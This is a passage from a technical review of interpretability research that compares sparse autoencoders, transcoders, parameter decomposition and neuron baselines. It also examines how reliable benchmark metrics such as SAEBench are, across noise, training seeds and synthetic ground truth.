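Most of these tests come from the developers of a method under test, who can choose networks that suit it. APD's developers designed two of the three networks they mainly tested it on. They also justified treating the columns of $W$ as the true mechanisms of the toy model of superposition by noting that the columns add up to the weights, that few are needed at once, and that each is simple. APD optimizes these same three properties, so a high score against mechanisms justified this way partly reflects how well the method meets its own objective.

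The columns of $W$ have independent support because the data consist of separate features that each use one column. The hidden identity matrix and $W_{\text{out}}$ have no such support.

Running each family of methods on the other's networks would be more convincing. The usual account of how the two families differ predicts that, on the hidden identity, a transcoder with a large dictionary should learn more latents than the two subcomponents SPD found. On the absolute-value layer, it predicts that parameter decomposition should not learn a part that memorizes $p$, because the correct parts already sum to the layer's weights and an extra part would change that sum. If VPD did learn a part for $p$, or the transcoder stopped splitting at a small number of latents, that would count against the account.

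## How sparse autoencoder rankings changed with the benchmark

The true features of real language models are unknown, so throughout 2024 researchers ranked SAEs mainly by the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, which is close to what SAEs are trained on. In 2025, a benchmark with more measures produced a different ranking, and comparisons with much simpler methods then raised the question of whether even the best SAEs were useful.

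### The frontier contest of 2024

The gated SAE came first, in April. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, and Gemma-7B. It had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than ordinary ReLU SAEs at every site, and needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. Because a gated SAE can take 50% more compute to train, they gave the ReLU SAEs dictionaries that were 50% larger. Three more types of SAE followed within the year.

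| Paper | SAE | Tested on | Result on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gated | One-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Better than ReLU |
| June 2024 | TopK | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Better than ReLU, comparable to gated |
| July 2024 | JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | Better than gated, as good as TopK or slightly better |
| December 2024 | BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | Better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU |

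The result in the last row is mixed because it depends on the metric. On Gemma 2 2B, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK has lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but lower loss degradation only at the sparsest level, with 16 active latents.

How good an SAE looks also depends on the scale used to measure its effect on loss. The largest TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations. Deleting those activations sharply raises GPT-4's loss, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstructions instead avoided 98.2% of that increase. But with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

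Human raters found little difference in interpretability between the types of SAE. For the gated SAE, 12 raters scored 342 latents as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable) without knowing which SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test gave $p = 0.06$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the two types were similarly interpretable. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 ratings across 81 SAEs and again found gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. Studies of this size could miss a moderate difference, but halving the number of active latents had not made them obviously easier to interpret.

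Some of the progress on the frontier may also have hidden a loss of interpretability. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, but 0.06% of 131,072 latents is 79, which would account for at least eight of the active latents on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that removing them might move JumpReLU's frontier back towards the gated SAE's.

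### Eight measures in place of one

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on the same data in the same order. They used one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and a wide range of L0 values. They scored every SAE on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
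| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a latent fires from a short description |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a known concept |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent stays silent when a more specific one fires |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a subject and leaves others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted signal from a classifier |
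| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |

Absorption follows from the pressure for sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the second implies the first. If the "short" latent's direction includes a component for the initial S, the general latent can stay silent on that word, which saves one active latent at no cost in reconstruction. The general latent then means "starts with S, except for an arbitrary list of words". To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe to find the direction for each initial letter. If the general latents contribute $m$ along this direction and the absorbing latents contribute $a$, a token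 affected by absorption scores

$$\frac{a}{a + m}.$$

The score is 1 if the general latent is silent, and 0.75 if it still supplies a quarter of the total.

For spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender as well as profession. They delete the SAE latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

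$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If deletion raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.76 and the best possible is 0.92, the score is 0.5. A good score requires the SAE to keep gender in a few latents that carry little else.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the reversed ranking

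At L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best frontier, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (whose penalty exponent falls during training) and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth on the frontier but led on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two classifier tests.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

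| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per initial letter | 3 | 1 |

The nested training explains both the weaker reconstruction and the lower absorption. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and there are too few of them to give every word its own latent. A general "starts with S" latent therefore has to fire on "short" too, or their reconstruction will lack that component. A BatchTopK SAE can leave the general latent off and use another in its place, which improves its reconstruction. Here it explains two percentage points more variance but has ten times as much absorption.

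The absorption result is somewhat weaker evidence because Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption, and two of them, Karvonen and Nanda, also worked on SAEBench. But Matryoshka SAEs do not train on the absorption score, and their lead on the classifier tests is harder to attribute to that design goal. This lead often disappears when L0 rises above 200, and for spurious correlation removal it does not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly. The nested losses also added about 50% to training time in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments. Unlike the gated SAE comparison, SAEBench does not account for this extra time, because it gives every SAE the same number of tokens.

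The same conflict between measures appears as dictionaries grow. Increasing their size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every SAE type. But absorption got worse (only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs), and spurious correlation removal also got worse for most other types. Researchers who judged progress by reconstruction would have kept building larger SAEs, even though these separated concepts less well.

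Among the other types, p-anneal did better than gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU, which was last on the frontier, had the best single-latent probing score of any type when its L0 was above 200. The types that were compared on reconstruction in 2024 often had similar scores on the new measures.

An SAE type's rank can also change when its training improves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first released *SAEBench* in a December post, in which ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other types. After the team adopted a better training recipe for the March 2025 release, ReLU SAEs had the most. The team thinks the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired, which left fewer working latents to absorb anything.

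### Transcoders against SAEs

Three comparisons of transcoders with SAEs on real models reached different conclusions. In 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reported that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. To test interpretability, the researchers inspected 50 random latents of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which kind each was. They judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

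Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs, found the opposite on loss. At equal L0, their transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the same MLPs' outputs, whereas the earlier work had found transcoders ahead on GPT-2 small. They offered four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may cope less well with larger models or with gated MLPs, which Gemma has and GPT-2 lacks.
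- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two implementations may contain an error.
- Other details of training, such as the learning rate and the treatment of dead latents, may have favoured SAEs in one study or transcoders in the other.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, then compared SAEs with ordinary transcoders and with a new kind, the skip transcoder. It adds a linear map from the MLP's input directly to its output:

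$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

The table shows detection, an automated interpretability score, and the percentage rise in the model's loss. Each cell lists results for the SAE, the ordinary transcoder and the skip transcoder, in that order, with a dash where there is no result.

| Model and active latents | Detection score (%) | Rise in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
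| Pythia-160M, 32 | 70.2, 78.7, 80.9 | 1.10, 1.23, 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 67.2, 77.5, 81.1 | 0.79, 1.46, 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 72.7, –, 83.8 | 0.49, –, 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 71.7, –, 79.4 | 1.50, –, 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 75.8, –, 79.6 | 1.60, –, 0.53 |

The claim in the paper's title holds for interpretability, but ordinary transcoders have worse loss than SAEs, as they did in Gemma Scope. Pythia-160M is small, has no gated MLPs, and the SAEs here used TopK, so neither Gemma's architecture nor JumpReLU is needed for SAEs to do better. Differences in training remain a good candidate explanation, since the first study used ReLU with an L1 penalty and both later ones used newer methods of selecting latents. The ordinary transcoder's results also look unstable, because its loss was worse with 64 active latents than with 32, although more should help.

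The SAE has an advantage on loss because it receives the MLP's output and only has to compress it, while a transcoder has to compute that output from the MLP's input. Loss is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them when the aim is to learn how the MLP works.

The skip connection also changes the comparison because L0 doesn't count it. In Pythia-160M, whose residual stream is 768 wide, $W_{\text{skip}}$ has 589,824 weights that are active on every token, while the 32 active latents together have 49,152. Explaining the layer's output requires explaining the linear map too, which Paulo and colleagues leave to future work. Adding a skip connection to an SAE would be pointless, since the SAE could use it to copy its input.

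The two studies of interpretability also compared transcoders with different SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used SAEs trained on the MLP's input, because a transcoder's encoder also reads that input, and found the two about equally interpretable. Paulo and colleagues used SAEs trained on the MLP's output and found that transcoders scored 8 to 10 points higher on detection in Pythia-160M. Some of that lead may therefore come from reading the input, which could be easier to interpret than the output, and not from learning to predict the output from the input. Adding an SAE trained on the MLP's input to the second study would test this.

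### Steering and detection against simple baselines

All these comparisons were between sparse dictionaries. In 2025, several groups used the same tasks to test methods that don't learn a dictionary.

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to bring a chosen concept into its text. SAE steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model answers a request. A second language model gives the answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

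SAEs averaged about 0.17 across two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored about 0.24. On detecting concepts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, difference in means scored about 0.94 and SAEs about 0.70.

Wu and colleagues had matched the SAE's latents to concepts using the latents' automatically written labels, while difference in means used labelled examples. When they also used the examples to choose the latent, detection rose to about 0.91 but steering didn't improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*: the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that promote it in the output. Discarding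 latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with some supervised methods. The original test had therefore measured the method of choosing latents as well as the SAE. But even tripling the average AxBench steering score for SAEs would raise it only to about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

For detection, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a classifier that uses the full activation vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE-based probes with standard ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks. It included conditions where an SAE's ready-made concepts might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to the standard methods brought no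 consistent improvement when a selection procedure chose the best probe for each task from its performance on held-out examples.

This is consistent with the probing results in SAEBench, which used a weaker baseline. Single SAE latents easily beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. A probe on the whole residual stream of another model, Pythia-1B, reached 94% on the same kind of task. Restricting the probe to one latent makes sense for testing whether an SAE isolates a concept, but someone who only needs a detector has no reason to do so.

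Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members had developed the gated and JumpReLU SAEs and released Gemma Scope, reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect, while single latents could not fit the training examples. Combining about 20 latents worked on familiar requests but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap with linear probes. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also generalized worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team therefore gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

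Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to results of this kind in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher who wants to detect harmful intent already has the concept and can collect examples of it to train a supervised method. An SAE needs no labels, so it should have the advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for, such as when a researcher searches a large set of texts for whatever distinguishes two groups.

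The distinction is a good one, and it explains why an SAE can be useful even if it loses every detection test. But claims about discovery also need to be tested against other methods, such as clustering the texts or asking a language model to read samples and propose differences. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on more exploratory tasks, such as finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, and obtained similar results with simple methods once they looked for them.

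### Neurons as the baseline

The simplest alternative to a learned dictionary is the set of neurons already in the model. Neurons had looked like a poor choice because they are polysemantic and many are active at once, but the second problem is easy to reduce by keeping only the strongest neurons on each token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared parts of the MLP itself with Gemma Scope SAEs and transcoders that had an L0 near 100, and found the MLP parts nearly as interpretable as the SAEs.

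*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* later examined how many transcoder latents are relearned MLP neurons. In the gated MLPs of recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two readings of the input and can be positive or negative. The researchers treat each sign as a separate unit with its own reading and writing directions. They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

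In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers but common in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma models, their share rose with model size, from 6% of the dictionary and 58% of activations at 1 billion parameters to 37% and 83% at 27 billion. The activation share is higher because neuron features fire over ten times as often as other latents. It also depends on how the transcoder is built. In a separate series of transcoders, it fell from 25% with 32,000 latents to 13% with 1 million.

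Neuron features were also the most reproducible part of the dictionary. In the smallest transcoder of that series, about 9,800 latents closely matched a latent in a run with another random seed, and about 7,600 of these were neuron features. The remaining latents poorly matched the MLP's Jacobian, the test that revealed memorization in Olah's toy layer. The reproducibility of neuron features may help explain why layerwise transcoders looked so consistent across seeds in the VPD comparison, though nobody has checked that model for neuron features.

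How well neurons do as replacements for the MLP depends on the measure:

| Measure | Better method |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Transcoders |
| Divergence of the model's output (KL) | Neurons, after a correction |
| Sparse probing | Neurons equal or better for all eight transcoders tested |
| Detecting specific two-word phrases | Transcoders |
| Consistency of a unit's strongest activations | About equal |
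| Consistency across weak and strong activations | Transcoders |

Keeping only the strongest neurons initially gave a worse reconstruction than always predicting the average output. The researchers then applied the correction in the second row, a linear map trained on both reconstruction error and KL divergence, and the neurons' KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction error alone, so the neurons' lead on KL divergence is partly due to the map being trained on that metric. Fitting the same kind of map to the transcoders' outputs would show how much of the lead remains.

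The two-word phrases provide the clearest evidence for using a learned dictionary. For 1,500 common phrases, the best transcoder latent responded to the phrase itself 76% of the time. The best neuron almost never did so, although neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on the probing test for the same phrases. A neuron that responds to many things can separate the test examples without representing the phrase.

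The last two rows of the table help reconcile conflicting claims about neurons. In SAEBench's test of automated interpretability, SAE latents clearly beat neurons, and Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE latents also beat sparsified neurons. Neurons look about as coherent as transcoder latents when a test shows a judge only a unit's strongest activations, but much worse when it samples the whole range. The right sample depends on whether the researcher plans to use the weak activations.

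### Choosing the measure by purpose

Researchers developing SAEs in 2024 knew that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier was only a proxy. Gao and colleagues noted that a sufficiently wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues said it was unclear how well their measures tracked usefulness. The frontier still remained the main result, probably because it was easy to compute and made papers easy to compare. Since everyone used the same proxy, a second group would find the same winner for the same reason, so replication couldn't expose the problem.

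Karvonen and colleagues do not combine their eight measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary without a particular use in mind. The intended use determines both how to weight the measures and which simple method an SAE or transcoder has to beat.

| Purpose | Useful measure | Simple method to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | A linear probe on all activations |
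| Steering a model's text | Ratings of the text produced | Prompting, difference in means |
| Finding unknown concepts | Discoveries that hold up on new data | Clustering, or a language model reading samples |
| Explaining a layer's computation | Effects of removing or changing parts | The layer's strongest neurons |

The comparison between VPD and transcoders belongs in the last row, so the failure of SAEs at detection is little evidence about it. But neither VPD's developers nor Cao and colleagues included sparsified neurons in their main comparisons, so a decomposition that beats every transcoder may still do no better than the network's own neurons.

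## Whether the evaluation metrics can be trusted

When two methods train on different objectives, comparing them on a measure that neither trains on avoids one source of bias. The comparisons between VPD and transcoders used intruder detection for this purpose, and evaluations of SAEs used probing and editing tests. But such a measure may be too noisy to separate the methods, or a method may score well on it without finding good parts.

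In May 2026, Chanin, who is also one of SAEBench's authors, published an audit of six of its measures. They include sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five. The audit starts from five requirements for a good measure:

- It rises with the true quality of an SAE, in cases where researchers know that quality.
- It rises over the course of training.
- It gives nearly the same score when someone repeats the test on the same SAE.
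- It separates SAEs by much more than their scores fluctuate between checkpoints.
- It ranks SAEs in the same order when someone changes a setting that should not matter.

A measure can meet some of these criteria and still be useless. For example, an arbitrary but fixed function of the latents would be perfectly repeatable.

### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin ran each test five times on the same public Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise.

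Suppose that two SAEs have the same true score and a researcher tests each of them once. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. The true $\sigma$ is unknown, so the standard deviation $s$ of the five runs has to stand in for it. The ratio $\Delta/(s\sqrt{2})$ then follows a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which stays between $-2.776$ and $2.776$ in 95% of cases. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

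$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

If $\sigma$ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77. The rest is the cost of estimating it from only five runs.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
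| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On targeted probe perturbation, an SAE would need to score nearly double the mean before one run each could show that it was better. On sparse probing, the smallest difference that one run each could detect is slightly larger than the 0.03 gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen-decoder baseline on the same layer of Gemma. If the test that found this gap was about as noisy as this one, a single pair of scores that close can't show that the trained SAE is better, or that the two are equally good.

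Repeating the test lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold is $t_{2S-2}\, s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% limit for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This is about $2.27\,s$ for three runs and $1.46\,s$ for five, or 0.020 and 0.013 for one-latent sparse probing. Chanin gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, but these values don't match the formula, and anyone using them would accept some differences too easily.

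All these thresholds concern repeated tests of a finished SAE. A difference above the threshold is good evidence that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but training both SAEs again with the same methods might reverse the order.

### Two measures that fall during training

Chanin trained four SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions with 50 or 100 active latents, on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at checkpoints during training. Scores for automated interpretability and both kinds of probing rose for all four SAEs, as did one of RAVEL's scores. Targeted probe perturbation rose when the test deleted ten latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it deleted 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal also fell for all four when the test deleted 50 or more latents, and it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of ten.

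A falling score could mean that the measure is bad or that the features have got worse, which can happen even while reconstruction improves. Artificial data can help to tell these explanations apart.

### Scores against known features

For this test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench (five types at seven sparsity levels) and built artificial versions of the probing and deletion tests. For example, four features with the same parent in the hierarchy replaced four professions. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with MCC, which scores how well an SAE recovers the true directions. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

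| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The spurious correlation removal metric tends to give better SAEs lower scores when 500 latents are deleted. It looks much better when ten are deleted, but at that setting a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

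The fixed number of deletions may explain this result. A perfect SAE keeps an unwanted feature in a single latent, so deleting ten latents also removes nine others that the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents loses less of this other information. The measure's correlation with MCC also depended on the generator, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions with different firing rates and strengths, although the altered versions had only five trained SAEs each.

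The evidence on targeted probe perturbation is more mixed. With ten latents deleted, the score improves during training but is unrelated to recovery, while with 500 deleted, it correlates with recovery but falls during training. A control experiment also counts against the 500-latent result. Chanin repeated the test on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to represent, where a good measure should show no relationship with quality, and the correlation was even higher, at 0.71. At all three settings, the measure also correlated negatively with F1, which scores whether latents fire at the right times.

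Chanin advises researchers to stop using both measures. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three SAEBench measures instead of five, which weakens the case for them. One of the three is absorption, which the audit did not cover because that measure diagnoses one specific fault. The problem also affects newer work. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a constraint tying each latent's encoder and decoder directions together, and uses spurious correlation removal to test whether the resulting latents are useful beyond reconstruction.

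### Close variants and different winners

Researchers often need to compare small changes to one method. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, with three seeds per variant. The table shows how much of the variation in four of the scores comes from each source.

| Measure | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
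|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

For one-latent sparse probing, the spread between seeds is almost four times the spread between variants, since $\sqrt{0.71/0.05} \approx 3.8$. A researcher who trains each variant once is therefore mostly comparing seeds, and could easily get a different winner with other seeds. For nine of the 34 scores in the audit, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. If all winners were random, the three seeds would have different best variants with probability $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac24 = 0.375$, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. The count of nine is therefore not evidence of a special problem, as the paper acknowledges.

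Seven scores passed the audit's test for a real difference between variants, which required the variant to account for more than 20% of the variation. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were two sae-probes scores and the RAVEL score in the table. But the 20% cut-off comes from simulations in which the training seed has no effect of its own. When seeds do matter, chance alone produces larger gaps between variants. An ordinary F test allows for this by dividing the variance between the variants' averages by a third of the variance between seeds, because each average covers three seeds. To pass, a score needs a ratio above about 4.1. Both sae-probes scores reach at least 7, but RAVEL reaches only about 3.

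Different measures also rank close variants in different orders. The average rank correlation between pairs of measures was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs, but 0.08 across the four similar ones. For the similar SAEs, the correlation between sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten was −0.4. These figures are rough because each ranking contains only four SAEs. Many of the scores are also versions of the same test, so the 0.44 doesn't represent agreement among independent measures.

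The correlation of 0.08 could also be due to noise, even if the measures capture the same quality. If a tenth of the variation in each score reflects real differences and the rest is independent noise, two measures of exactly the same quality would have a correlation of about 0.1. Whether the measures are noisy or capture different qualities, winning on a few of them after one training run is poor evidence that a small change helped.

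The audit does not cover intruder detection, but the same caution probably applies to it. On Qwen, retraining could plausibly reverse the order of ASPD and the transcoder, but it is unlikely to erase their large lead over VPD.

### The measure that held up best

The sae-probes test was the most reliable measure. Using 113 tasks instead of five would reduce noise by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$ if the tasks were independent, and the standard deviation with one latent was about nine times smaller. The test also chooses each probe's regularization strength by cross-validation, so the result depends less on one fixed setting. Its scores varied five to seven times as much across the very different SAEs as between checkpoints, compared with about two times for automated interpretability and 14 times for reconstruction error.

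But probing, like intruder detection, cannot show whether a decomposition has found the right directions or weights. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE so that each latent wrote the wrong one, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Only the RAVEL score fell, from 0.697 to 0.290. The useful range of sae-probes scores is also narrower than it looks, because an SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.745.

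The audit has its own limits. All its training experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, though the noise tests gave similar patterns on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The very different SAEs had one training seed each, and the close variants had three. Automated interpretability needs text and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so neither can be tested on artificial activations. Their scores can be repeatable and improve with training even if they don't measure the right thing. The ground truth for the other measures comes from a single benchmark, which Chanin helped design.

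### Consistency across training seeds

Agreement between training runs might be a more neutral criterion. It needs no labelled concepts or language-model judge, and SAEs, transcoders and VPD don't train on it directly. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat it as an essential test of SAEs. If each run produces different latents, people have to interpret them again every time and can't tell which ones result only from the random seed. They measure agreement by the MCC between two learned dictionaries, which reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations.

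Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs disagree, they cannot both have recovered the true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem. If every activation is an exact combination of at most $k$ directions, different combinations always give different activations, and the data are varied enough, then the dictionary is unique apart from order and scale. For a dictionary of $d$ directions, the theorem guarantees this with a particular set of

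$$k \binom{d}{k}^{2}$$

examples. Even for their toy test, with $d = 16$ and $k = 3$, this is 940,800 examples, while the test used 50,000. The TopK SAE still recovered the features with an MCC of 0.97, so the number is not a minimum. But it is far beyond reach for a real SAE, which also never reconstructs exactly, so the theorem offers little assurance about language models.

Experiments on artificial data give more direct support. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several methods under 16 settings that varied the number of features and how unequally they fired. Agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and agreement between the latents' activations correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. But these correlations pool easy and hard settings, and agreement and recovery both fall as settings get harder, so they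 may overstate how well consistency indicates the better method within one setting.

### Stable results can be wrong

A network's own neurons would get a perfect consistency score because they are the same every time someone looks at them, even though many are polysemantic. Consistency can therefore come from a method's restrictions as well as from the data.

Archetypal SAEs require each decoder direction to be close to a weighted average of representative data points, and their developers reported that this made them more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that all the runs had started from the same decoder. When they gave the runs different starting points, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 during training, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17. Ordinary SAEs that shared the archetypal starting point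 were also more stable than archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance throughout training, because only runs that start apart and move together give evidence that the data determine the result.

Training from different starting points does not remove errors that every run shares. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with too low an L0 mix features. The data and the loss cause this mixing, so independent runs would probably agree on similar mixtures. Choosing L0 by consistency could make the problem worse. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small in their main experiment and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. In their comparison of settings, lowering the number of active latents from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable latents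 from 50% to 62% but worsened reconstruction.

The same study shows that ranking SAEs by consistency can give the opposite order from ranking them by reconstruction. At an L0 of about 63, 81% of the latents in L1 SAEs were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the L1 SAEs explained 83% of the variance and TopK explained 89%. Song and colleagues, however, had found TopK more consistent than L1. The two groups used different models, training settings and scores. Brzozowski and Chung mention differences in the number of dead latents as a possible reason for a similar conflict in earlier work.

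Real features can also fail to recur across runs, so low consistency does not show that a method has found nothing real. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs seemed to divide the same plane in different ways. In GPT-2, unstable latents also occupied a region that recurred across seeds, though their individual directions did not. These results fit the VPD developers' suggestion that a network may have several equally faithful decompositions.

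### What counts as the same latent

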